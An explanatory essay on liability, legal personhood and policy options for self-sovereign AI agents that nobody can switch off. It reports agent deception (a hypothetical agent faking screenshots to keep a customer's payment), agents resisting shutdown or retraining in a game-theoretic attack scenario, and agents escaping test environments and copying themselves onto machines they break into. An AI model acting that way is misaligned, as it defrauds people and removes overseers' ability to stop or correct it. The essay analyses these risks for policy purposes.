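Stopping an agent does not repay the people it has already harmed. Suppose a self-sovereign agent has $50,000 in its wallet, including $20,000 that a customer paid for software. The agent sent fake screenshots and never wrote the software, and the person who launched the agent has vanished. To get the money back, the customer needs someone to sue, something to seize, and someone a court can order to act.

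### What the customer can do now

The customer cannot sue the agent, because the law does not treat AI software as something that can owe money. Qu and colleagues note that courts instead look to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Not knowing that person's name does not always prevent a lawsuit. In 2022 a New York court let LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, sue unknown hackers and deliver the court papers by sending a token to their wallet. The court also had about $1.3 million of USDC frozen there.

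What the customer can seize depends on what the wallet holds. If it holds USDC, a court can order the issuer, Circle, to freeze the coins. If it holds bitcoin, a court can declare that $20,000 of it belongs to the customer but cannot move the coins without the private key, which may be inside sealed hardware.

A court can also order a hosting company to switch off a copy of the agent, or a freelance site to close the agent's account, but neither order gets the customer's money back. Switching off the agent could even make repayment impossible, because nobody can recover the bitcoin if the only copy of the key is lost with the machine.

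### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, but a machine that learns changes its own rules as it runs. Since neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, it would be unfair to blame them for the result. The machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

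Hu and Rong think the responsibility gap is wider for sovereign agents. Matthias's critics and followers mostly assumed that someone could still switch the machine off, even if it was hard to say who was to blame. On decentralised infrastructure there may be no such person, and each supplier has a good reason to disclaim what happens in the layers above it. A cable operator is no more answerable for the data it carries than a highway authority is for where drivers go. Validators process transactions without judging their purpose, and the owner of a machine with sealed hardware cannot see what it is running. Hu and Rong compare this to the political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", in which an outcome has so many contributors that none meets the conditions for blame. In their account, the contributors are spread across separate layers of technology with no organisation above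 them to assign responsibility, so accountability "systematically evaporates".

The argument is convincing for the suppliers, at least until they know what they are supplying. Once the customer obtains a court order identifying a particular machine, its owner can no longer claim ignorance. The argument applies much less to the person who launched the agent, who chose the sealed hardware and gave up the means of control, knowing that nobody would be able to intervene later.

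Matthias's premise is also too strict for the law, even if it holds in ethics. Employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even acts the employer had forbidden. The keeper of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. In these cases, liability falls on whoever chose to create the risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

Courts have so far taken the same approach to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Florida, where a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to go ahead over a teenager's suicide.

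People who profit can be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Lido, a DAO that had never registered as a company, was a partnership, and that several large investment firms, as partners, could owe its debts. A developer who receives part of an agent's surplus could face a similar claim. The payments are visible on the blockchain, and an exchange that converted them to dollars probably knows who received them.

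The customer's problem is therefore mostly enforcement. The law would hold the maker liable, but the maker is missing, and if the agent kept all its earnings, there may be no profits to trace. Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter people who launch agents anonymously or for ideological reasons. They would keep some liability for anyone who materially enables an agent or benefits from it, especially where required safeguards are missing. It is hard to decide who should count as benefiting. A hosting company that charged the agent $24 a day for a month earned $720 from it. Making that company repay $20,000 would give every host a strong reason to check its customers, but it would also punish hosts that had no practical way of knowing.

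### No legal status

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against legal personality for AI in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), when the European Parliament was considering a category of "electronic persons". They accepted that the law could create such a category, since it already treats companies as persons, but they thought doing so would be morally unnecessary and dangerous. They warned that people could use electronic persons to escape their own obligations, and that an electronic person that violated someone's rights might have no assets to pay compensation.

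Both worries have precedents. The International Tin Council, a body of governments with its own legal personality, ran out of money in 1985 and left large debts. English courts held that the member governments did not have to pay them.

Refusing to make agents legal persons keeps responsibility on people, which is the right result whenever those people can be found. Courts can already act against property without a person to sue, which weakens the objection that in the customer's case this refusal leaves no defendant to sue for the $50,000. American prosecutors bring forfeiture cases against the property itself, which is why some have names like *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. A legislature could give victims of agents a similar action without making the agents persons, though this wouldn't solve the problem of the key.

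### Limited personality, with a bond

Qu and colleagues consider a narrower status for practical reasons. Under it, a victim could sue the agent, and a court could fine it, forbid it from certain actions, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. None of this implies that the agent has rights like a human being's. If the agent had deposited a $50,000 bond with an insurer or a court before it began trading, the customer could collect $20,000 from the bond no matter who held the key to the wallet.

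Legal personhood might also deter the agent from causing harm. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that companies respond to fines without being conscious. Companies are deterred through people who fear lawsuits and prison, but an agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so it too would have something to lose.

A fine can't take more than the agent has, which limits how well it deters fraud. Suppose an agent with $30,000 cheats a customer out of another $20,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, it repays the $20,000 and can lose at most its own $30,000 to a fine. The 90% chance of keeping $20,000 is worth $18,000, while the 10% chance of losing $30,000 costs only $3,000. The fine would have to exceed $180,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. A fine that bankrupted the agent would also end its future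 earnings, but an agent that barely covers its costs has little future profit to lose.

Legal personality can also protect people who should answer for the harm. If the agent had $50,000 and caused $200,000 of harm, and its owner had limited liability, $150,000 would go unpaid. Qu and colleagues would therefore combine legal personality with continued liability for the people behind the agent.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises two further objections, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with little money. A business with $1 million in a single company risks all of it when a customer sues, but if it splits the money evenly among twenty entities, it risks only $50,000 per lawsuit.

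Zucca's other objection is that many of the entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $500,000 a year and will very rarely pay twice that. If all the claims come from one shared defect with a 1% chance of appearing each year, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50 million in a year when the defect appears. An insurer that had saved only enough for the average would go bankrupt. Zucca therefore thinks the model developer's incentive matters most, but under current rules the developer bears only a small part of the cost.

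### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that an agent might not need a new status, because American company law already offers one. In outline, his method was as follows:

1. A person forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement says that it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
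3. The person transfers the software to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves a company with no members and software in charge.

Most statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override that rule. Other lawyers dispute his reading, and nobody knows whether a court would accept it.

The customer would benefit from having a company to sue, with a name and an address in a public register. A court could order the company to pay and dissolve it if it didn't, but the agent could keep running after losing its legal personality, because dissolving a company does not move coins out of a wallet or stop a program on rented machines.

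Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies without human controllers would flourish first in crime and terrorism, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. An algorithm can't be sent to prison as a human crime boss can. The company would also give the algorithm an identity, so people dealing with it would not know that no human controlled it.

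LoPucki thought governments would struggle to respond. They often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to another jurisdiction in days. States also compete for registration fees, so a state that banned such companies would lose business to states that allowed them. American law moved further in the direction he feared in 2025, when the US Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to report who owns or controls them.

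His prediction about crime is less certain. An agent that already has a cryptocurrency wallet can commit fraud without a company, and registering a company creates records for the police to follow. A company would be more useful for things the agent can't do with only a wallet, such as opening a bank account or leasing a warehouse, and for making stolen money look like revenue.

### Personality as an adjustable bundle

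The three proposals so far treat legal personality as something an agent either has or lacks, though Qu and colleagues would limit it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and three colleagues instead describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve particular problems. A society can separate these, so it could make an agent answerable for its contracts without letting it vote or having to decide whether it is conscious.

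Maritime law shows how a small bundle can work. A supplier with an unpaid bill can bring a claim against the ship itself, and a court can have the ship arrested and sold even if the owner is overseas. This liability doesn't give the ship any rights. Applied to the agent, the same idea would allow a claim for the $20,000 against the wallet without giving the agent any rights.

This is a better approach than a vote for or against personhood, since the arguments for letting victims sue an agent are different from the arguments for letting it own land. But somebody still has to make the difficult decisions about what goes into each bundle, and companies that own agents would lobby for the rights and against the duties. Courts may also never be able to reach an agent with copies in many countries and a key in sealed hardware, whereas a ship eventually has to enter a port, where an official can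 hold it.

### Whether rights would make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a larger bundle of rights, mainly to protect people rather than to compensate customers. They argue that advanced AI systems would be less likely to attack people if they could own property, make contracts and sue for injuries.

The argument starts with an AI whose goals differ from those of the people around it. People would like to switch it off or retrain it. The AI can work this out, so it has a reason to act first, and people who realise this have a reason to act even sooner. The table gives invented payoffs for this situation, with the AI's first in each pair. The last column adds 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, because they can then trade.

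| The AI | People | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | Keep the peace | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| Keeps the peace | Attack | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Attacks | Keep the peace | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Attacks | Attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, the AI and people face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if they are peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

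With trade, an AI gets 7 from peace and 5 from attacking if people are peaceful. Attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so with these numbers, peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other has more than a one in three chance of being peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein think this trade depends on legal rights. An AI that cannot enforce a contract has no assurance of being paid for its work, and one that cannot own property may have its pay taken away. They think a bare promise never to switch the AI off would be less effective, because people would have little reason to keep it once it became inconvenient, whereas both sides have a reason to continue trading as long as they gain from it.

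The main objection is that property makes an AI stronger. AI Frontiers, which is open to personhood, accepts that a capable agent could use ownership and contracts to accumulate wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. If years of trading made the AI in the table so rich that a successful attack would bring it 9 instead of 5, attacking would again be better for it whatever people do. The trade meant to secure peace would then have given it a reason to attack. The argument also weakens if the AI stops needing people. If trade adds only 1 to its payoff, peace is worth 4 to it and attacking is worth 5.

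AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth even without legal rights. A self-sovereign agent already does so on a small scale by holding its own key. But legal ownership would make oversight harder by protecting the agent's money, where people have the most leverage left. A government usually has to justify freezing a legal person's property in court, but it has nobody to answer to when trying to freeze an ownerless wallet.

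Salib and Goldstein's argument is more persuasive for an AI that people can still switch off, because they could grant it rights, see how it behaved, and withdraw the rights if the experiment went badly. With an agent nobody can stop, they could withdraw the rights on paper, but the agent would keep whatever it had bought. People also have less reason to make peace with a small agent that sells blog posts, because it could not realistically attack anyone on the scale the argument assumes.

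### The law in late 2026

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personality, declare that it is not conscious, or both. Four of the bills have become law, according to AI Frontiers.

| State | Year enacted | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personality to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities |
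| North Dakota | 2023 | Denies personality to AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" |

The description of Utah's law comes from AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Tennessee's law passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the laws in force that September. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed other bills as pending in June in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Only Ohio's legislature was still in session by then, so the bills in the other three states would normally have to start again. In September a Kentucky legislator,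 Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Sponsors of the early bills against AI personhood were mainly worried about rights for rivers and animals. More recent sponsors have talked about religion, marriages to chatbots, and companies blaming their software for accidents. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, as saying AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post by researchers who surveyed the bills, argues that a ban adds little because the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

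These laws do not change the defrauded customer's position today, because no agent was a legal person before they passed. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an agent as a legal person in some future case, as they might otherwise have done. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that it intrudes on the courts' powers, and the case was pending in June. AI Frontiers points out that the four laws do not address whether software may run a company, which is already a legal person. Some newer bills would bar AI from holding corporate office.

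Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may go in the opposite direction. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). An AI agent would manage the company day to day, and at the agent's direction the company could own property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name. Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026) notes that each AIC would have a single human or corporate member, and that the official who would run the scheme wrote the proposal with the founder of the company building it.

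The plan would help the customer in one way, because the state would know who the member is. But the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the bill also seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. The protection has conditions. A lawyer who writes as The Innovation Attorney explains in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that a contract would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. A customer could therefore lose a contract claim because of records that only the company keeps. On a website for corporate lawyers, Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet". He also reported that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work.

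In October James Comer, who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. The draft would run the scheme as a test under state supervision, but it would exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law many of the records that companies file with regulators. That would make it harder for outsiders to learn how the test had gone.

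Argentina has gone a step further with a bill that would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. President Javier Milei sent it to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), and Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that committee debate resumed in August. Even the most autonomous version needs a human representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature, as Stanciuc explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. If the agent in the example had belonged to such a company, the customer would have had a named person to pursue, but a fraud committed a year later might fall outside what the promoter had agreed to cover.

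Both plans link every company to a person, but neither would have helped find the maker who vanished, because someone who meant to disappear would have had no reason to register.

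## Ban, restrict or admit: the policy positions

Liability and company registration work when a court can find someone to hold responsible. Governments also need a policy for agents whose makers never come forward. They could try to stop people building self-sovereign agents, make it hard for the agents to operate, or let the law-abiding ones do business. The choice depends partly on whether anyone can prevent such agents from appearing.

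### Are self-sovereign agents inevitable?

Dean Ball thinks they are. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, he compares their arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem. He doesn't call it a good thing, but he believes that no regulation will prevent it, including a ban on publishing model weights. Qu and colleagues are more cautious. They call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility" and argue that none of the usual obstacles rules them out. The argument has four premises:

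1. Somebody will want to release such an agent.
2. The agent will be able to pay its way.
3. Hosting companies cannot all refuse it.
4. The law will not deter everyone.

The premise about motive holds if even one person is willing to release such an agent. Ball says the people he met would do so as performance art, or because they are convinced that mere mathematics can never be unsafe. Qu and colleagues add a commercial motive, since an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform can keep earning after a platform suspends its account. But a developer can get that benefit by using several platforms while keeping control of the wallet. People who want to make money will therefore mostly build agents they can stop, and agents that their developers can't stop will come mostly from people with other motives.

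The evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs is weak. They have lost money in most tests with real customers, and it isn't clear how many trade successfully. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a study of more than 1,900 projects by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities. Most AI-agent platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously, although their tokens had a combined valuation of more than $3 billion. Token holders lost $191.7 million in total. Even if agents can't support themselves, a few self-sovereign agents might still exist, because a donor could keep one running for years without any earnings.

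The strength of the premise about hosting companies depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose 200 companies rent out suitable machines and each has a 95% chance of turning the agent away. If they do decide independently, the chance that all 200 refuse is less than 1 in 28,000, and on average ten accept. But they don't when a law or a shared blacklist gives them all the same reason to refuse. A single host could also switch the agent off by itself, so the agent needs at least two willing hosts, with no single authority able to order both to shut it down.

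Ball thinks deliberately releasing such an agent may one day be a crime. Qu and colleagues say launching one may be cheap enough for someone anonymous to take the legal risk. No law deters everyone, though, and a ban could be judged by how many agents are still released, as people judge a law against theft by how much theft there is.

### Some agents or many

These premises support the claim that some self-sovereign agents will exist much better than the claim that many will. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to release one, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success within a year is 99.3%, and on average five people succeed. If better security and enforcement cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one success falls to 39% in a year but is still 99.3% over ten years. Self-sovereign agents are therefore close to inevitable in both cases, but the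 better security and enforcement reduce the average number of successful releases over the decade from about fifty to about five.

Ball accepts that the number of such agents is very uncertain. If agents can't make much money on their own, there may be few of them, but he can also imagine them multiplying on a vast scale. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", and add that even rare agents could matter, as early malware and botnets did. Rare agents would matter if they could do serious harm individually or copy themselves faster than people remove them, but a few that only sell blog posts would not.

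One reader of Ball's essay found it outrageous that people at AI companies keep calling this outcome inevitable. Ball works for OpenAI, which doesn't make his argument wrong, but each attempt's chance of success depends partly on which models AI companies publish and how well they guard the others.

### A warning about "unstoppable" agents

IC3 also warned of the risks in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how AI and cryptocurrency might combine, which the University of Bern's CRYPTO group (2026) announced on 8 June. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) define "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" in the survey as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an ordinary service agent might escape its test environment and copy itself. Allen and colleagues worry that such an agent could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and that even one with a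 harmless purpose could do damage if its developer specified its goal badly.

Based on the 2025 RepliBench tests, the survey concludes that copying to outside machines is still beyond current models, which struggle in particular with identity checks. In Palisade Research's later experiment, agents copied a working model onto weakly defended machines by breaking into them, which required no identity check. Identity checks therefore do more to stop agents that rent computers than agents that break into them.

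"Unstoppable" also overstates the problem the survey goes on to pose, which is how to detect and shut down agents on infrastructure where no single party can intervene. Several parties acting together might still be able to stop them. Allen and colleagues leave the problem as an open research question and describe the combination of AI and cryptocurrency as at a very early stage.

### Not building them

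The simplest policy is for developers not to make agents that people cannot control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argued for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

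Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels of agent autonomy against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that many of the risks grow as people give up control. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes the developers never foresaw. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake.

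"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". The paper does find that some benefits, such as efficiency and help for disabled people, can grow with autonomy. Its conclusion is therefore better understood as a comparison with semi-autonomous agents, which can provide most of these benefits while people keep some control.

For self-sovereign agents, however, a rule about writing code restricts the wrong thing. Ordinary coding agents write and run new code every day, but the companies that host them can switch them off. An agent that used only tools its developer had written could still spread across so many hosts that no single party could stop it. A more suitable ban would prohibit developers from giving up the power to stop an agent. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers build reliable override systems.

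Vitalik Buterin objected to self-sovereign agents for a different reason when Sigil Wen announced Automaton. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his reply of 19 February, which began "Bro, this is wrong." He argued against lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI. An assistant gets feedback whenever its user complains, but an automaton's only feedback might be a change in its balance. Buterin thought the result today was "slop" that solves no real problem. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he said, the same distance would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity.

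According to CryptoRank, he also denied that Automaton was sovereign and accused the project of encouraging people to ignore their dependence on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That dependence doesn't affect his argument about feedback, because an agent running on published weights would be just as far from human correction and harder to stop.

The main objection to a ban is that it binds only people who obey it. Ball adds that banning self-sovereign agents could make matters worse, as he thinks the War on Drugs did, because agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime. The comparison is only partly convincing, because drug dealers have customers who can't buy the same product legally, whereas anyone who wants a blog post or a software fix can get it from an ordinary agent. A self-sovereign agent shut out of lawful work might therefore run out of money rather than turn to crime.

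### Making the environment less hospitable

Qu and colleagues propose putting controls on the services agents need. Hosting companies could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, and platforms could charge fully automated accounts more or require a person to approve sensitive steps. Ball would end anonymous access to large amounts of computing power at companies such as Amazon Web Services. Allen and colleagues note that the stablecoin issuer Tether, like Circle, has frozen tokens at the request of authorities enforcing sanctions.

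This approach works on agents that are already running, even if nobody knows who made them. Small costs can also have a large effect on agents with thin margins. If each copy of an agent has a surplus of $2 a day and needs a new hosting account every month, a $20 account-opening fee takes a third of its $60 monthly surplus, and a $60 fee takes all of it. An honest customer who keeps one account for years pays the fee once.

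Some controls can work before anyone identifies a culprit. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that nobody can reverse a blockchain payment. They suggest spending caps, limits on the number of transactions, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions if its spending suddenly speeds up. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, gives similar advice to public services and businesses. Some agents work through a customer's own browser, and the service cannot tell them from the customer, so he recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation and a way to undo the result.

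Identity checks are easier to get around. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site where agents can hire people for physical tasks, and an agent could presumably hire someone to open an account too. Financial checks also have a gap, because in 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, decided that exchanges count as money transmitters but people who only use cryptocurrency do not. Most checks therefore take place where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them directly on computing may never make that swap, although the people it pays probably will.

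Efforts to protect people from censorship could also protect agents. On the day he criticised Automaton, Buterin promoted FOCIL, a proposed change to Ethereum that would let several randomly chosen participants force transactions into the next block. He said that FOCIL, combined with another proposal, would get almost any transaction through within one or two 12-second rounds. If a government tried to exclude a dissident or an agent running a fraud, either would then avoid most of the delay that Tornado Cash users faced.

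Every measure of this kind burdens honest users. A small company that rents servers automatically can look much like an agent making copies of itself, and some people have good reasons not to identify themselves to a hosting company. The checks also have to be widespread, because agents can move to a country or company that doesn't carry them out.

### Admitting agents that identify themselves

Ball would use some of the same controls but admit law-abiding agents. Each agent would have a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. An agent working for someone would have one traceable to that person, and a self-sovereign agent would have its own. Businesses could then blacklist agents that committed crimes and have those agents' assets frozen, while continuing to trade with the others. Ball would also bar self-sovereign agents by default from buying houses or operating machinery such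 as bulldozers, and he would protect people's right to speak anonymously online.

His strongest argument is that if every business refuses to deal with self-sovereign agents, an honest agent gains nothing by staying honest. Blacklisting only the dishonest ones would give the rest a reason to stay honest, because they could lose their customers.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how such identifiers might work. Each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one conversation with one user, would have an identifier linked to information such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents, and any agents it had created or that had created it. In one scenario, an agent sets up several others to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The scheme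 would have to stop attackers from altering or forging identifiers, or attaching somebody else's to their own agent.

Chan and colleagues suggest that services admit agents without identifiers but limit how often they can use the service, and require identification mainly for large payments or for contacting people. In most of their design, however, the company running the AI issues the identifier and investigates complaints, and a self-sovereign agent may have no such company. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents people run for themselves would need another system, but leave its details for later work.

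*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) recommends identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central provider. An agent could create its own identifier this way, but it could also create many and return under a new name whenever a business blacklists it. New identifiers therefore have to be expensive or difficult to get.

*Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarises work by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard on whether "untethered" AI agents should have to hold a minimum amount of capital. An agent is untethered if nobody can usefully trace it to a legally accountable person or institution. The requirement would give such an agent money to lose. Cowen and Pearson are replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up.

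As with a fine, the deposit an agent forfeits for fraud has to be large if businesses rarely catch it. If they catch one fraud in ten and each fraud earns the agent $500, the deposit has to exceed $5,000, which many honest agents couldn't afford.

Ball also considers giving one identifier to all the agents that run on the same model, so that one agent's crime could bar the rest. He thinks this would encourage the AI systems that will soon do most AI research to align their successors well, though he would require far more than one crime before barring a model's agents. If one crime were enough, and 10,000 independent self-sovereign agents ran on the same model, each with a 0.01% chance of committing a crime in a year, the model would have a 63% chance of being barred within the year. A competitor could also get a model barred by using it to commit crimes.

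Identifiers also create risks for the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force companies to reveal who uses an agent, and that advertisers could track an agent to learn its user's preferences. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target specific agents and their users. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system he describes, and doubts that Americans would trust one run by the federal government.

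### Keeping agent markets apart

Agents might do less harm if they traded mainly with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. Its "permeability" is how much events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them as they trade. Tomašev and colleagues want limits set before trading starts, which could make the sandbox less permeable.

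A sandbox could, for example, limit withdrawals. Suppose the agents in it can together take out only $100,000 a day. If a faulty trading strategy creates $2 million of false profits, they need at least 20 days to withdraw them, which gives people time to notice and stop further withdrawals. The case for separation is stronger if agents tend to fail together. Allen and colleagues observe that a prompt that breaks one model's safety rules often works on others, so one trick could affect many agents on the same day.

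Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed sandbox would have no value. Agents need electricity and computers, which people supply and expect to be paid for. A company could restrict its own agents to a sandbox, but a self-sovereign agent with a wallet could ignore it and sell directly to people. Most payments through x402 use the same stablecoins that people use, so a sandbox would have to divide a market that people and agents already share.

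### How the positions compare

| Position | Whom it binds | What it costs honest users | Does it work on an agent already released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building them | Developers who obey the law or share the objection | Agents that nobody can switch off; ordinary agents remain available | No |
| A less hospitable environment | Hosting companies, platforms, exchanges and coin issuers | Identity checks, fees, delays and some mistaken freezes | Yes, unless it steals computing power or finds hosts that don't carry out checks |
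| Admission under identifiers | Agents that want lawful customers, and the businesses that check them | Registration, deposits and some privacy | Only if enough businesses refuse or restrict unidentified agents |
| Separate agent markets | Agents whose owners put them there, and whoever controls withdrawals | Slower or smaller payments between agents and people | Hardly, if it can sell directly to people |

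Governments could combine several of these policies. For example, a ban on releasing self-sovereign agents would reduce the number of attempts, and checks by hosting companies would make fewer of those attempts succeed. The policies conflict when an agent that has no owner and has done nothing wrong asks for service. Ball would serve it if it had an identifier, while someone who wants to limit the number of agents would turn it away.

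Ball's policy could reduce the share of self-sovereign agents that commit crimes and still increase crime. Suppose that excluding all such agents leaves 100 in operation, 60 of which commit crimes. If admitting the lawful ones lets the population grow to 1,000 and only 10% commit crimes, there are 100 criminal agents instead of 60. For admission to reduce that number below 60, the population would have to stay below 600 at the same 10% rate, or the rate would have to fall below 6% in a population of 1,000. Nobody has the data to say whether admission is more likely to increase or reduce crime.

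### Standards adopted by late 2026

China has gone furthest in adopting a standard. On 26 June 2026 its market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). Its seven parts include rules for identity codes, and state television described a unified identity system for all AI agents. The standard is also meant to help companies adopt agents more cheaply. Identity codes are most useful when developers apply for them, but someone releasing an agent anonymously has little reason to apply.

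In the United States, a senior intelligence official, Doug Cossa, called in August for digital identities for agents and said that federal agencies had no unified system for them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Industry groups have also produced frameworks. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which is based on open standards. On Ethereum, a standard called ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents and their reputations, but Allen and colleagues point out that recording a claim on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate.

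In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. A year later, engineers were still debating the basics. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity specialist, attended the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the problem came up in several working groups, and asks why people want to identify agents and what this would mean for those the agents act for. A standard that identifies who an agent acts for would help with most commercial agents, but a self-sovereign agent may not act for anyone else.
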